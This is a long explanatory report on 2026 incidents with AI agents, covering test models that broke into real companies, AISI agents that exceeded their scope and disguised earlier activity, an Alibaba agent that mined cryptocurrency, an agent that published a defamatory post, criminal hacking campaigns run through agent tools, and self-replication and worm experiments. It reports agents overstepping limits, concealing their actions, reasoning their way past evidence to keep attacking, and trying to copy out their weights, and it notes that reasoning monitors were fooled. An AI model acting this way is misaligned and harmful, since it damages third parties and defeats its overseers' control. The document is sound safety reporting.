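Irregular's tests led to similar incidents at other companies. In August, a day after launching its first coding agent, Meta became the third large developer to report one (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta had told its model to break into a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The News also relayed a report by The Information, which cited unnamed sources, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1,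 had altered the victim's internal systems. OpenAI described another case in which an Irregular test named a fictional target after a real web domain. The descriptions from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are so alike that one badly named scenario may account for all three.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by Irregular in May. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, Google knew by July but confirmed the intrusions only in September, after the newspaper had asked about them. Google argued that the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Other developers may also have decided not to disclose similar incidents, so the published cases are probably an undercount.

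### Anthropic's second look

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now considers it a mistake to have relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers tested what the models had responded to by changing the evidence at points in the transcripts and rerunning the model from there. When it saw stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue,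 and calls this "biased reasoning". Anthropic also found "recklessness", a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The research model that had stopped on its own also looked less reassuring in the reruns, because it kept attacking in most of them. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The figures therefore show a difference between the models but cannot be used to predict how often any of them would attack a real company.

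Anthropic's first search also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, unable to abort its task, broke into third-party systems. The company did not find out until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. One of its newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's written insistence that everything was simulated.

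On 9 October Anthropic disclosed other unauthorised actions by its agents. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), the agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The New York Times, quoted by Willison, reported that agents had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them.

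### The British institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident while the companies were searching their logs. It was running seven models on simulated networks, where their task was to break in and find protected data. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

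There were 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, which went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case, which involved fake identities, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. The project's maintainer rejected the code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

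AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the first unauthorised action. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

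Faulty tasks were part of the cause here too. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside its scope, much as agents at OpenAI had faced targets they could not break into. But some AISI agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the tasks would remove one cause of the misbehaviour but not eliminate it.

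### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

An earlier case involved ordinary tasks rather than a hacking test. At the end of 2025, a team at Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an agent model called ROME. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code and operating a computer by typed commands. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

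Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration fault or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had also diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs. No task had called for either action. In response, the team tightened the sandbox and added safety examples to the training data.

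Mining is a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, which the Institute for Security and Technology lists as an indicator. Unlike the behaviour in the other cases, it did not help the agent with its task. The technical report describes the episode in only a few paragraphs, too little for outsiders to judge why the agent started mining.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In August, the company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K3, had escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, confirms that the model reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI objected that Frontier Security had misconfigured the testing tool. Frontier Security replied, and the dispute grew to include the model's guardrails as well as the sandbox's settings.

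Both sides accept that the model got online, but they disagree about whether it had to bypass any restrictions to do so. The case resembles the ones at Irregular if the settings left the network open, or the Hugging Face attack if the model found a way out of a closed sandbox. In either case, Frontier Security, as the operator, was responsible for checking the sandbox before the test began.

### Barriers, open doors and attempts to stop the agents

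| Case | Barrier between the agents and the internet | How the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Sandboxes without internet access | Through a previously unknown software flaw |
| OpenAI, public websites | None, since the task allowed web access | With permission, which they then exceeded |
| Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | One that the developers believed was in place | Through a connection left open by mistake |
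| AISI | None, by choice | With permission, which they then exceeded |
| ROME | Restrictions on the training servers | By opening an unauthorised connection |
| Kimi K3 | Disputed | Disputed |

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case in which agents overcame a barrier that was working as its builders intended. ROME may be another such case. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, a configuration error gave the agents internet access. Axios corrected its story on this point, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, with an editor's note explaining that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". The open connection explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's September findings suggest that they did not do so only because they mistakenly believed they were in a simulation.

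No agent in these cases is known to have kept running after its developer or tester tried to stop it, but in most cases nobody tried, because the runs had finished long before anyone looked. The clearest example of people stopping agents during an incident comes from AISI, where all the runs ended within the hour.

At OpenAI, stopping the agents took longer. The measures taken in early July closed one route, but agents in the next round of tests found another within a day or so. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was off. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which was receiving little traffic and which they had overlooked for six days. OpenAI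 gives no sign that this version had resisted shutdown or hidden.

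## What have people done with agents that no AI company supervises?

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents had done because they had started those agents and kept the logs. Since early 2026 many other people have started their own agents, some to run errands, some as experiments and some to commit crimes. An AI company may still run the model behind such an agent, but nobody at the company chose the agent's task or is following its progress.

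### What OpenClaw does between messages

OpenClaw is a free harness that can keep an AI agent working while its user is away, whereas a chatbot acts only when someone writes to it. It became popular in early 2026, after earlier versions called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A user installs it on a computer or a rented server, picks a model and connects it to a messaging service.

*Agents of Chaos* describes two ways OpenClaw can start work without a message from a person. One is the "heartbeat", which by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to read a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, such as an unanswered email. The other is a schedule of jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning. OpenClaw also keeps notes in text files that the agent can search, so the agent can resume a task days later.

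The agent's instructions are also text files, which the agent can edit. One of them, SOUL.md, sets its personality, and the default version describes the file to the agent as "yours to evolve". An operator may therefore not know what the instructions contain two months after writing them.

OpenClaw works with both closed and open-weight models, and an agent keeps its notes, instructions and logins when its operator switches it to another model.

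### How much of Moltbook was autonomous?

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. According to *Agents of Chaos*, it had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. That figure is a poor measure of how many agents were active, and a worse one of how many acted on their own. When the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed in early February, it counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether a post came from an agent or from a person using a script.

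404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Moltbook a prime example of how people overhype agents, reporting that a huge amount of human activity on the site was passed off as interesting AI behaviour.

Even when a model wrote a post, the agent's owner may have told it to join the site, given it a character to play or suggested the subject. A heartbeat can produce a post without anyone's involvement at that moment, but only because somebody put Moltbook on the checklist. The share of autonomous posts is therefore hard to define as well as measure. Moltbook is good evidence that thousands of people were willing to connect agents to a public site, but we can learn little from it about what agents do when left alone.

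### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, gives a closer view because the researchers controlled the setting and kept the records. They ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) with 20 gigabytes of storage, where it could run any command. Each had an owner who had set it up and could change its permissions. The twenty testers were allowed to write to agents they did not own, impersonate people, or try to wear the agents down.

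Many of the eleven failures the paper documents come from confusion about who was entitled to give orders. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information and were fooled by false identities. Some damaged the systems they ran on, and in one case an outsider gained partial control of a system. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to each other and spread libellous claims.

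One agent overreacted badly to a request for confidentiality. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The agent could no longer use email and may not have protected the secret.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to help forge an email, another withstood an attempt at manipulation, and agents warned each other about suspicious requests. The study gives no failure rates, and its testers were trying to find failures, so it can't show how often an ordinary user would meet these problems. It shows that they occur with both an open-weight and a closed model. A model provider would struggle to prevent the confusion over authority, because the information about who owns the agent is in the harness, which the owner runs.

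The researchers were surprised by how little the agents did unprompted. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction. An agent could have added the next steps of a long task to its own heartbeat checklist and worked through them, but the agents very rarely did this, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. They usually asked for more detailed instructions instead. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run during the study, which may partly explain this. But after an update in the second week of February fixed some of the faults, the researchers still saw no agent do this without explicit instructions.

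There were exceptions, such as an agent that spent several hours setting up an email service, comparing providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions. These agents also used models from early 2026. In the criminal campaigns described below, from the second half of the year, agents worked on a single target for a day or more.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the same month, an OpenClaw agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Willison (2026) noted that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh and his "prejudice". In the post, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because an AI had written it.

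Shambaugh gave his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every new code contribution, to limit the load on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone.

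Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw about the agent's post took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. Ars Technica then covered the story, but withdrew its article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations it attributed to Shambaugh.

At first nobody knew who was running the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh thought a person might have ordered the attack, or told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. He also thought the agent might have come up with the idea itself, based on its instructions. OpenClaw's default personality file tells an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. If the file also described the agent as a specialist in scientific coding, Shambaugh thought, it could have treated his rejection as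 an attack on its purpose.

In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said that he had not commissioned the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

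The operator's account favours the second explanation, but he is unnamed and has an obvious reason to deny having ordered the attack. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had argued that it hardly mattered which explanation was true, since one person with a hundred such agents could defame thousands of people either way. That is fair from the victim's side, but preventing a repetition requires a different remedy in each case. If the operator ordered the post, he used the agent to harass someone; otherwise, the mistake was to let an agent publish under its own name with nobody reading what it wrote.

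The Decoder also reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between several AI models. If different companies served those models, no single company received all of the agent's requests. GitHub could see the public side of the dispute and could have suspended the account, but the agent was still active there days after the attack.

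### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates several agents working on one problem. The user gives it a starting point and a goal. The agents record their discoveries on a shared board and use them to decide what to try next. A person can optionally add hints to the board. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) describes the program as a general problem-solving engine. Many people use it for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Its developer, known only as le1xia0, says he did not design it for hacking attacks.

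On 25 September 2026 a Chinese-speaking attacker began using Cairn to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that within about three weeks the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached those of more than 100 companies. The attacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Antipov's *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (2026) adds that some jobs ran for over five days.

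Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign because the attacker had left Cairn control panels open to the internet. In September another security company, Gambit, had reported that criminals were using Cairn and similar tools. Fagerland knew that people often leave the panels of such tools open, so he looked for them with the search engines Censys and Shodan. Starting around 2 October, he found more than 20 open Cairn panels that were probably in criminal use. He attributes 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, to this attacker or group. The panels displayed the targets, the instructions and the agents' progress, so he could follow the break-ins as they happened.

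The count of 100 companies rests partly on the agents' own reports of success. *Agents of Chaos* documents false reports by agents, which gives some reason to doubt the count. But there is other evidence. Antipov reports that NorForge found a working means of access that someone had left on a large parts supplier's website. Reuters identified the victims from the panels and contacted them. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a site that held only product information. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken action after the incident and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. Two smaller businesses also confirmed they were victims, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

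Fagerland estimated that running the models cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites attempted and $50 for each successful break-in. He had no bills to check this against, and the figure leaves out the attacker's servers and time. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, relays an argument by Florian Roth of Nextron Systems that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small company mostly faced crude automated scans, but at these prices an agent can spend a day on a small company's forgotten web pages.

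### The campaign that Gambit found

Gambit's earlier report, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), describes a similar campaign that began in July. Sela reconstructed it from a server where the attacker had kept tools, logs and stolen data. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies. The stolen data included at least 600,000 payment card records from just two of the victims.

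The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a completed scan for weaknesses, whether or not a break-in followed. It comes from the attacker's own review of 101 scans and is easily confused with Fagerland's $50. Gambit put the cost of the whole campaign at $12,000 to $18,000.

The attacker used three open-source programs. Strix looked for weaknesses, Cairn carried out break-ins from start to finish, and a general-purpose agent called Hermes directed the campaign and did some of the hacking. A person typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions. Most were a few words long, and many told the agent what to do after it broke in. This is far more human direction than Fagerland saw, though Sela says it amounted to only a few prompts per target.

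The agents also did damage that would not have helped a thief. Antipov reports that in one case an automatic routine for removing traces of the break-in deleted 180 database tables, including the backups.

Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who ran Hermes on a DeepSeek model. The agent gathered information about its targets and listed their weaknesses, but its attempt to break in by itself stalled at first. Zorz reports that by November CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI agents of this type at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though CISA gave no total.

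### Which models the attackers used, and who could have noticed

The logs in Gambit's case show which models the attacker used. Cairn ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Strix ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker reached the models through OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to many model providers.

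At least one company, and probably several, handled requests from this campaign while it was going on. Spending on one OpenRouter customer account reached $7,005.71 in four weeks. Some requests went to Claude, a closed model that Anthropic could have withdrawn or restricted. According to Sela, the attacker had settled on Opus 4.6 after newer models refused the work. So the newer models' safeguards had an effect, but an older model from the same developer was still on sale.

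A provider that receives the requests may not recognise them as part of a crime. Companies hire penetration testers to do the same work with the same tools, and Fagerland found many apparently legitimate tests on open Cairn panels. A provider can't tell from a single request to look for weaknesses in a website whether the owner has agreed. Requests from one account to test hundreds of unrelated shops would be more suspicious, as would instructions to clear traces, but a provider that receives only part of the traffic may not see the pattern.

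The evidence on the campaign that began on 25 September is weaker. Claims Journal says the models were apparently a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Antipov names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used together with Claude Code, and explains that this is inferred from the names of processes on the panels. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, but users can connect it to other companies' models, so its name on a panel doesn't establish that a Claude model did any of the work or that Anthropic received any requests.

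It is also unknown who hosted the DeepSeek model. Its weights are public, so the attacker could have run it on his own machines or paid DeepSeek or another host for access, in which case the host would have received his requests. A paid service seems more likely, because the attacker in Gambit's case paid for access to the same model and used it with the same program.

A host may know little about the model it serves, as an incident in November showed. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the company's hosted copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a publicly available derivative that rarely refuses anything, and customers who requested the original got answers from the derivative for just over two days. The derivative did as well as the original on tests of ability, but it refused only one of a standard set of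 100 harmful requests, while the original refused 98.

### Malware that queries a model

In both retail campaigns, the agents worked from the attacker's side, and the victims' computers never ran or contacted a model. Some malware, however, contacts a model after it reaches a victim's computer.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed a program called LameHug to Ukrainian government bodies. The program sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

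LameHug used a copy of the model that Hugging Face made available online instead of carrying its own. At 4 bits each, the model's 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB, more memory than most office computers have to spare. Because the model ran online, a host received the program's requests and could have blocked the accounts behind them.

A month later, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had not seen it in an actual attack, and researchers at New York University then identified it as a prototype they had built. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a program for running models privately. A criminal who copied the design and ran Ollama on his own server would send no requests to any AI company. Worms that spread using an open-weight model have also come from research laboratories.

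### How much a person still directed

The table lists the cases by how much a person decided, from the most to what may be the least.

| Case | What a person decided | What the model or agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | The victims and the requests sent to the model | The exact commands |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Most of the tasks and the general direction | How to carry them out, and sometimes whom to obey |
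| Retail campaign found by Gambit | The targets, and a few short prompts for each | The way into each company |
| Cairn campaign from 25 September | The type of target and one short instruction | Every step from the first probe to the break-in |
| MJ Rathbun, by its operator's account | The general purpose of contributing to software | To attack a person, and what to write about him |

Moltbook has no place in the table because its posts range from text that people typed to text that agents produced on a schedule.

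The criminal agents took over a lot of skilled work, but in each case a person chose the crime. Apart from side effects such as the deleted backups, the agents kept to the purpose they were given, and a more obedient model would have served the attackers just as well. MJ Rathbun is the only agent here that may have adopted a harmful aim nobody gave it, and the evidence for that is an anonymous operator's account.

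## Can an AI system copy itself and pay for itself without people?

In controlled tests in 2026, open-weight models broke into computers that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable, then set up working copies of themselves on those computers. No one has confirmed a case of this outside a test. Some companies say their agents already pay their own bills, but no independent source has confirmed it.

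### The four parts of autonomous replication

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the British institute AISI, breaks autonomous replication into four abilities. The model has to obtain money or computing power, get its weights out of the place where its developer keeps them, and start a copy on another machine. The copy then has to keep its access to that machine and avoid coming back under human control. AISI wrote 20 groups of tasks that test these abilities separately. In one, the model had to open an account with a cloud company. In another, it had to set up copies of itself across a network, and the copies then had to do the same.

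In the accompanying paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report that the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

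Every model failed a simulated version of the identity check that a bank might require. Models also struggled to set up lasting copies and to get weights past realistic protection. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replication. It also noted that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes each task separately might still fail to combine them.

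Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

Some systems can do without parts of the list. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent that runs on one does not have to extract its weights. An agent that takes over other people's machines does not have to pay for them. Three experiments in 2026 used both shortcuts and mainly tested whether an agent could start a copy of itself on a new machine.

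### A model that installs itself on another computer

Earlier experiments gave the model access to the machine it was meant to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the model to break into that machine first. They work with Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments with OpenAI's o3.

Each run used two connected but otherwise isolated computing environments on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. One environment held the agent and a set of weights. The other ran a web application with a security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt, instructing it to break in and install a working copy of the model and its harness, and nobody intervened after that. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

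| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

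Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since a determined operator can reword a request or modify an open-weight model so that it doesn't refuse. But it makes a large difference to the rates for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model, which both refused more than half the time.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 refers to installing Qwen rather than itself. The researchers used Qwen because Opus is a closed model. Anthropic could have cut Opus off at any step, but it had no control over the Qwen copy that Opus left behind.

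Most of the Claude models' failures came after they had broken into the target. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in moving the weights and getting the model to run. Qwen3.6-27B had trouble both breaking in and getting the model to run. It gained control in 28 of the 48 runs it did not refuse, copied the weights in 27, and got the model running in 16.

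The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them. It broke into the next machine, installed itself and passed on its prompt, and the new copy did the same. The chain reached the last machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

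That was one successful demonstration, and other results suggest such chains would usually break. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers saved each successful copy and started the next stage from it. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% at the third stage. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three stages (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001), though copies that could keep trying would do better.

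The agents had a lot of help. The prompt gave them the target's address, and each target had a single, easy flaw and no defences. The web application stored login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The target also had GPUs with enough memory for the model. Few servers on the open internet have such GPUs, and the researchers think finding one an agent could break into would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

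### A worm that runs on its victims' GPUs

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, that used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. The new worm was designed to install the model on any machine it reached that had a suitable GPU. Copies elsewhere sent their requests to those GPUs, which let the worm infect machines too small to run the model.

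The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Windows and Linux servers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. A single attempt to break into a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but the copies shared information and kept retrying the machines that were hard to break into.

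The worm could also exploit flaws discovered after its model was trained, because its harness supplied it with public descriptions of them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against three such flaws. Repairing a single flaw, which would have stopped a traditional worm, would therefore not have stopped this one.

Most of the 20.4 copies were copies of the harness rather than of the model. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, and even these did not run the model in the seven-day runs. To save hardware, the researchers supplied all inference from a shared pool of GPUs. In separate tests on machines with real GPUs, installation of the model succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm starting with one GPU.

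The researchers also gave the worm tools that packaged its code, installed what it needed and launched the new copy. The model kept making errors when it tried to set itself up without these tools, but with them it started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Every machine in the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. But the researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide or survive removal, so a criminal version could be harder to get rid of.

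### Fifteen television boxes and eight simulated devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a post for Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from being able to replicate without a GPU server, on cheap household devices such as internet-connected ovens and television boxes. The post describes several separate experiments, none of which shows the whole process on such devices.

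In one test, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android television boxes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) per second. At that speed, a 500-word reply takes about half an hour. People set up the system, so the test shows only that the boxes can run the model.

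In another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at this set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies could in this way get better at spreading without any change to their weights.

The test that drew most attention used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. A worm on one of them had to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

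In these trials, GLM-5.2 installed a model with eight billion parameters, not a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success.

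To spread by itself, a small model would have to be as good at the task as GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a small model would be limited to the speed of the hardware it had taken over, whereas GLM-5.2 ran on a proper server.

### Did the researchers build the tests to succeed?

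Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that they left the target machines open. In Kurtzer's view, the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

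His criticisms apply unevenly to the three designs.

| | Palisade's Qwen runs | Guan and colleagues | Anthropic's eight machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people tell the system to spread? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent have to find its targets? | No | Yes, within the test network | Yes, within the test network |
| Did it have to break in? | Yes, through one easy flaw | Yes, through many kinds of flaw | No |
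| Did the model that did the work copy itself? | Yes | Only in the separate GPU test | No |

Kurtzer is right that Anthropic's test involved no hacking and was not self-replication in the strict sense, since one model installed a different one. Neither point applies to Palisade's Qwen runs, in which a model broke into a machine and installed its own weights there. In most of those runs the researchers' software started the next stage, but in the chain across four rented machines each copy launched the next one.

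In all three experiments, people told the systems to spread, so the results show whether a system can replicate but not whether it would try to on its own. This limitation hardly matters if the concern is a criminal releasing a worm, because the criminal supplies the intention, but it matters a great deal if the concern is an agent deciding to spread by itself.

The evidence on whether models try to copy themselves is thin and comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a group of servers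 and put under operational pressure. Some models therefore try to copy themselves when the circumstances encourage it, although AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts.

All three teams made the targets easy, but that did not guarantee success. In Palisade's test, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in the 132 runs they did not refuse, although they had the same help as GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 succeeded where the smaller models in Anthropic's test failed. The tests can distinguish between models and show progress from one generation to the next, but they don't measure how often an agent would succeed against an ordinary company's network.

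Other security specialists criticised Palisade's test on similar grounds. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say the files are so large that they would produce a lot of suspicious traffic in a monitored network.

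Larger models take much longer to copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took up about 119 GB in Palisade's experiment. A connection of one gigabit per second, common between servers, can transfer that in about 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need more than 13 hours. A compressed eight-billion-parameter model, at 4 GB, would take less than half an hour over the same home connection. Small models are thus much easier to spread, but they are the ones that failed to complete Anthropic's test.

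### How quickly copies would multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect a system that spread across household devices to be slow, with the number of copies doubling in a matter of days. Suppose that it doubles every three days, starting from one copy, and that nobody removes any. After *t* days there are

copies = 2^(*t* ÷ 3)

After 30 days the number has doubled ten times, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies.

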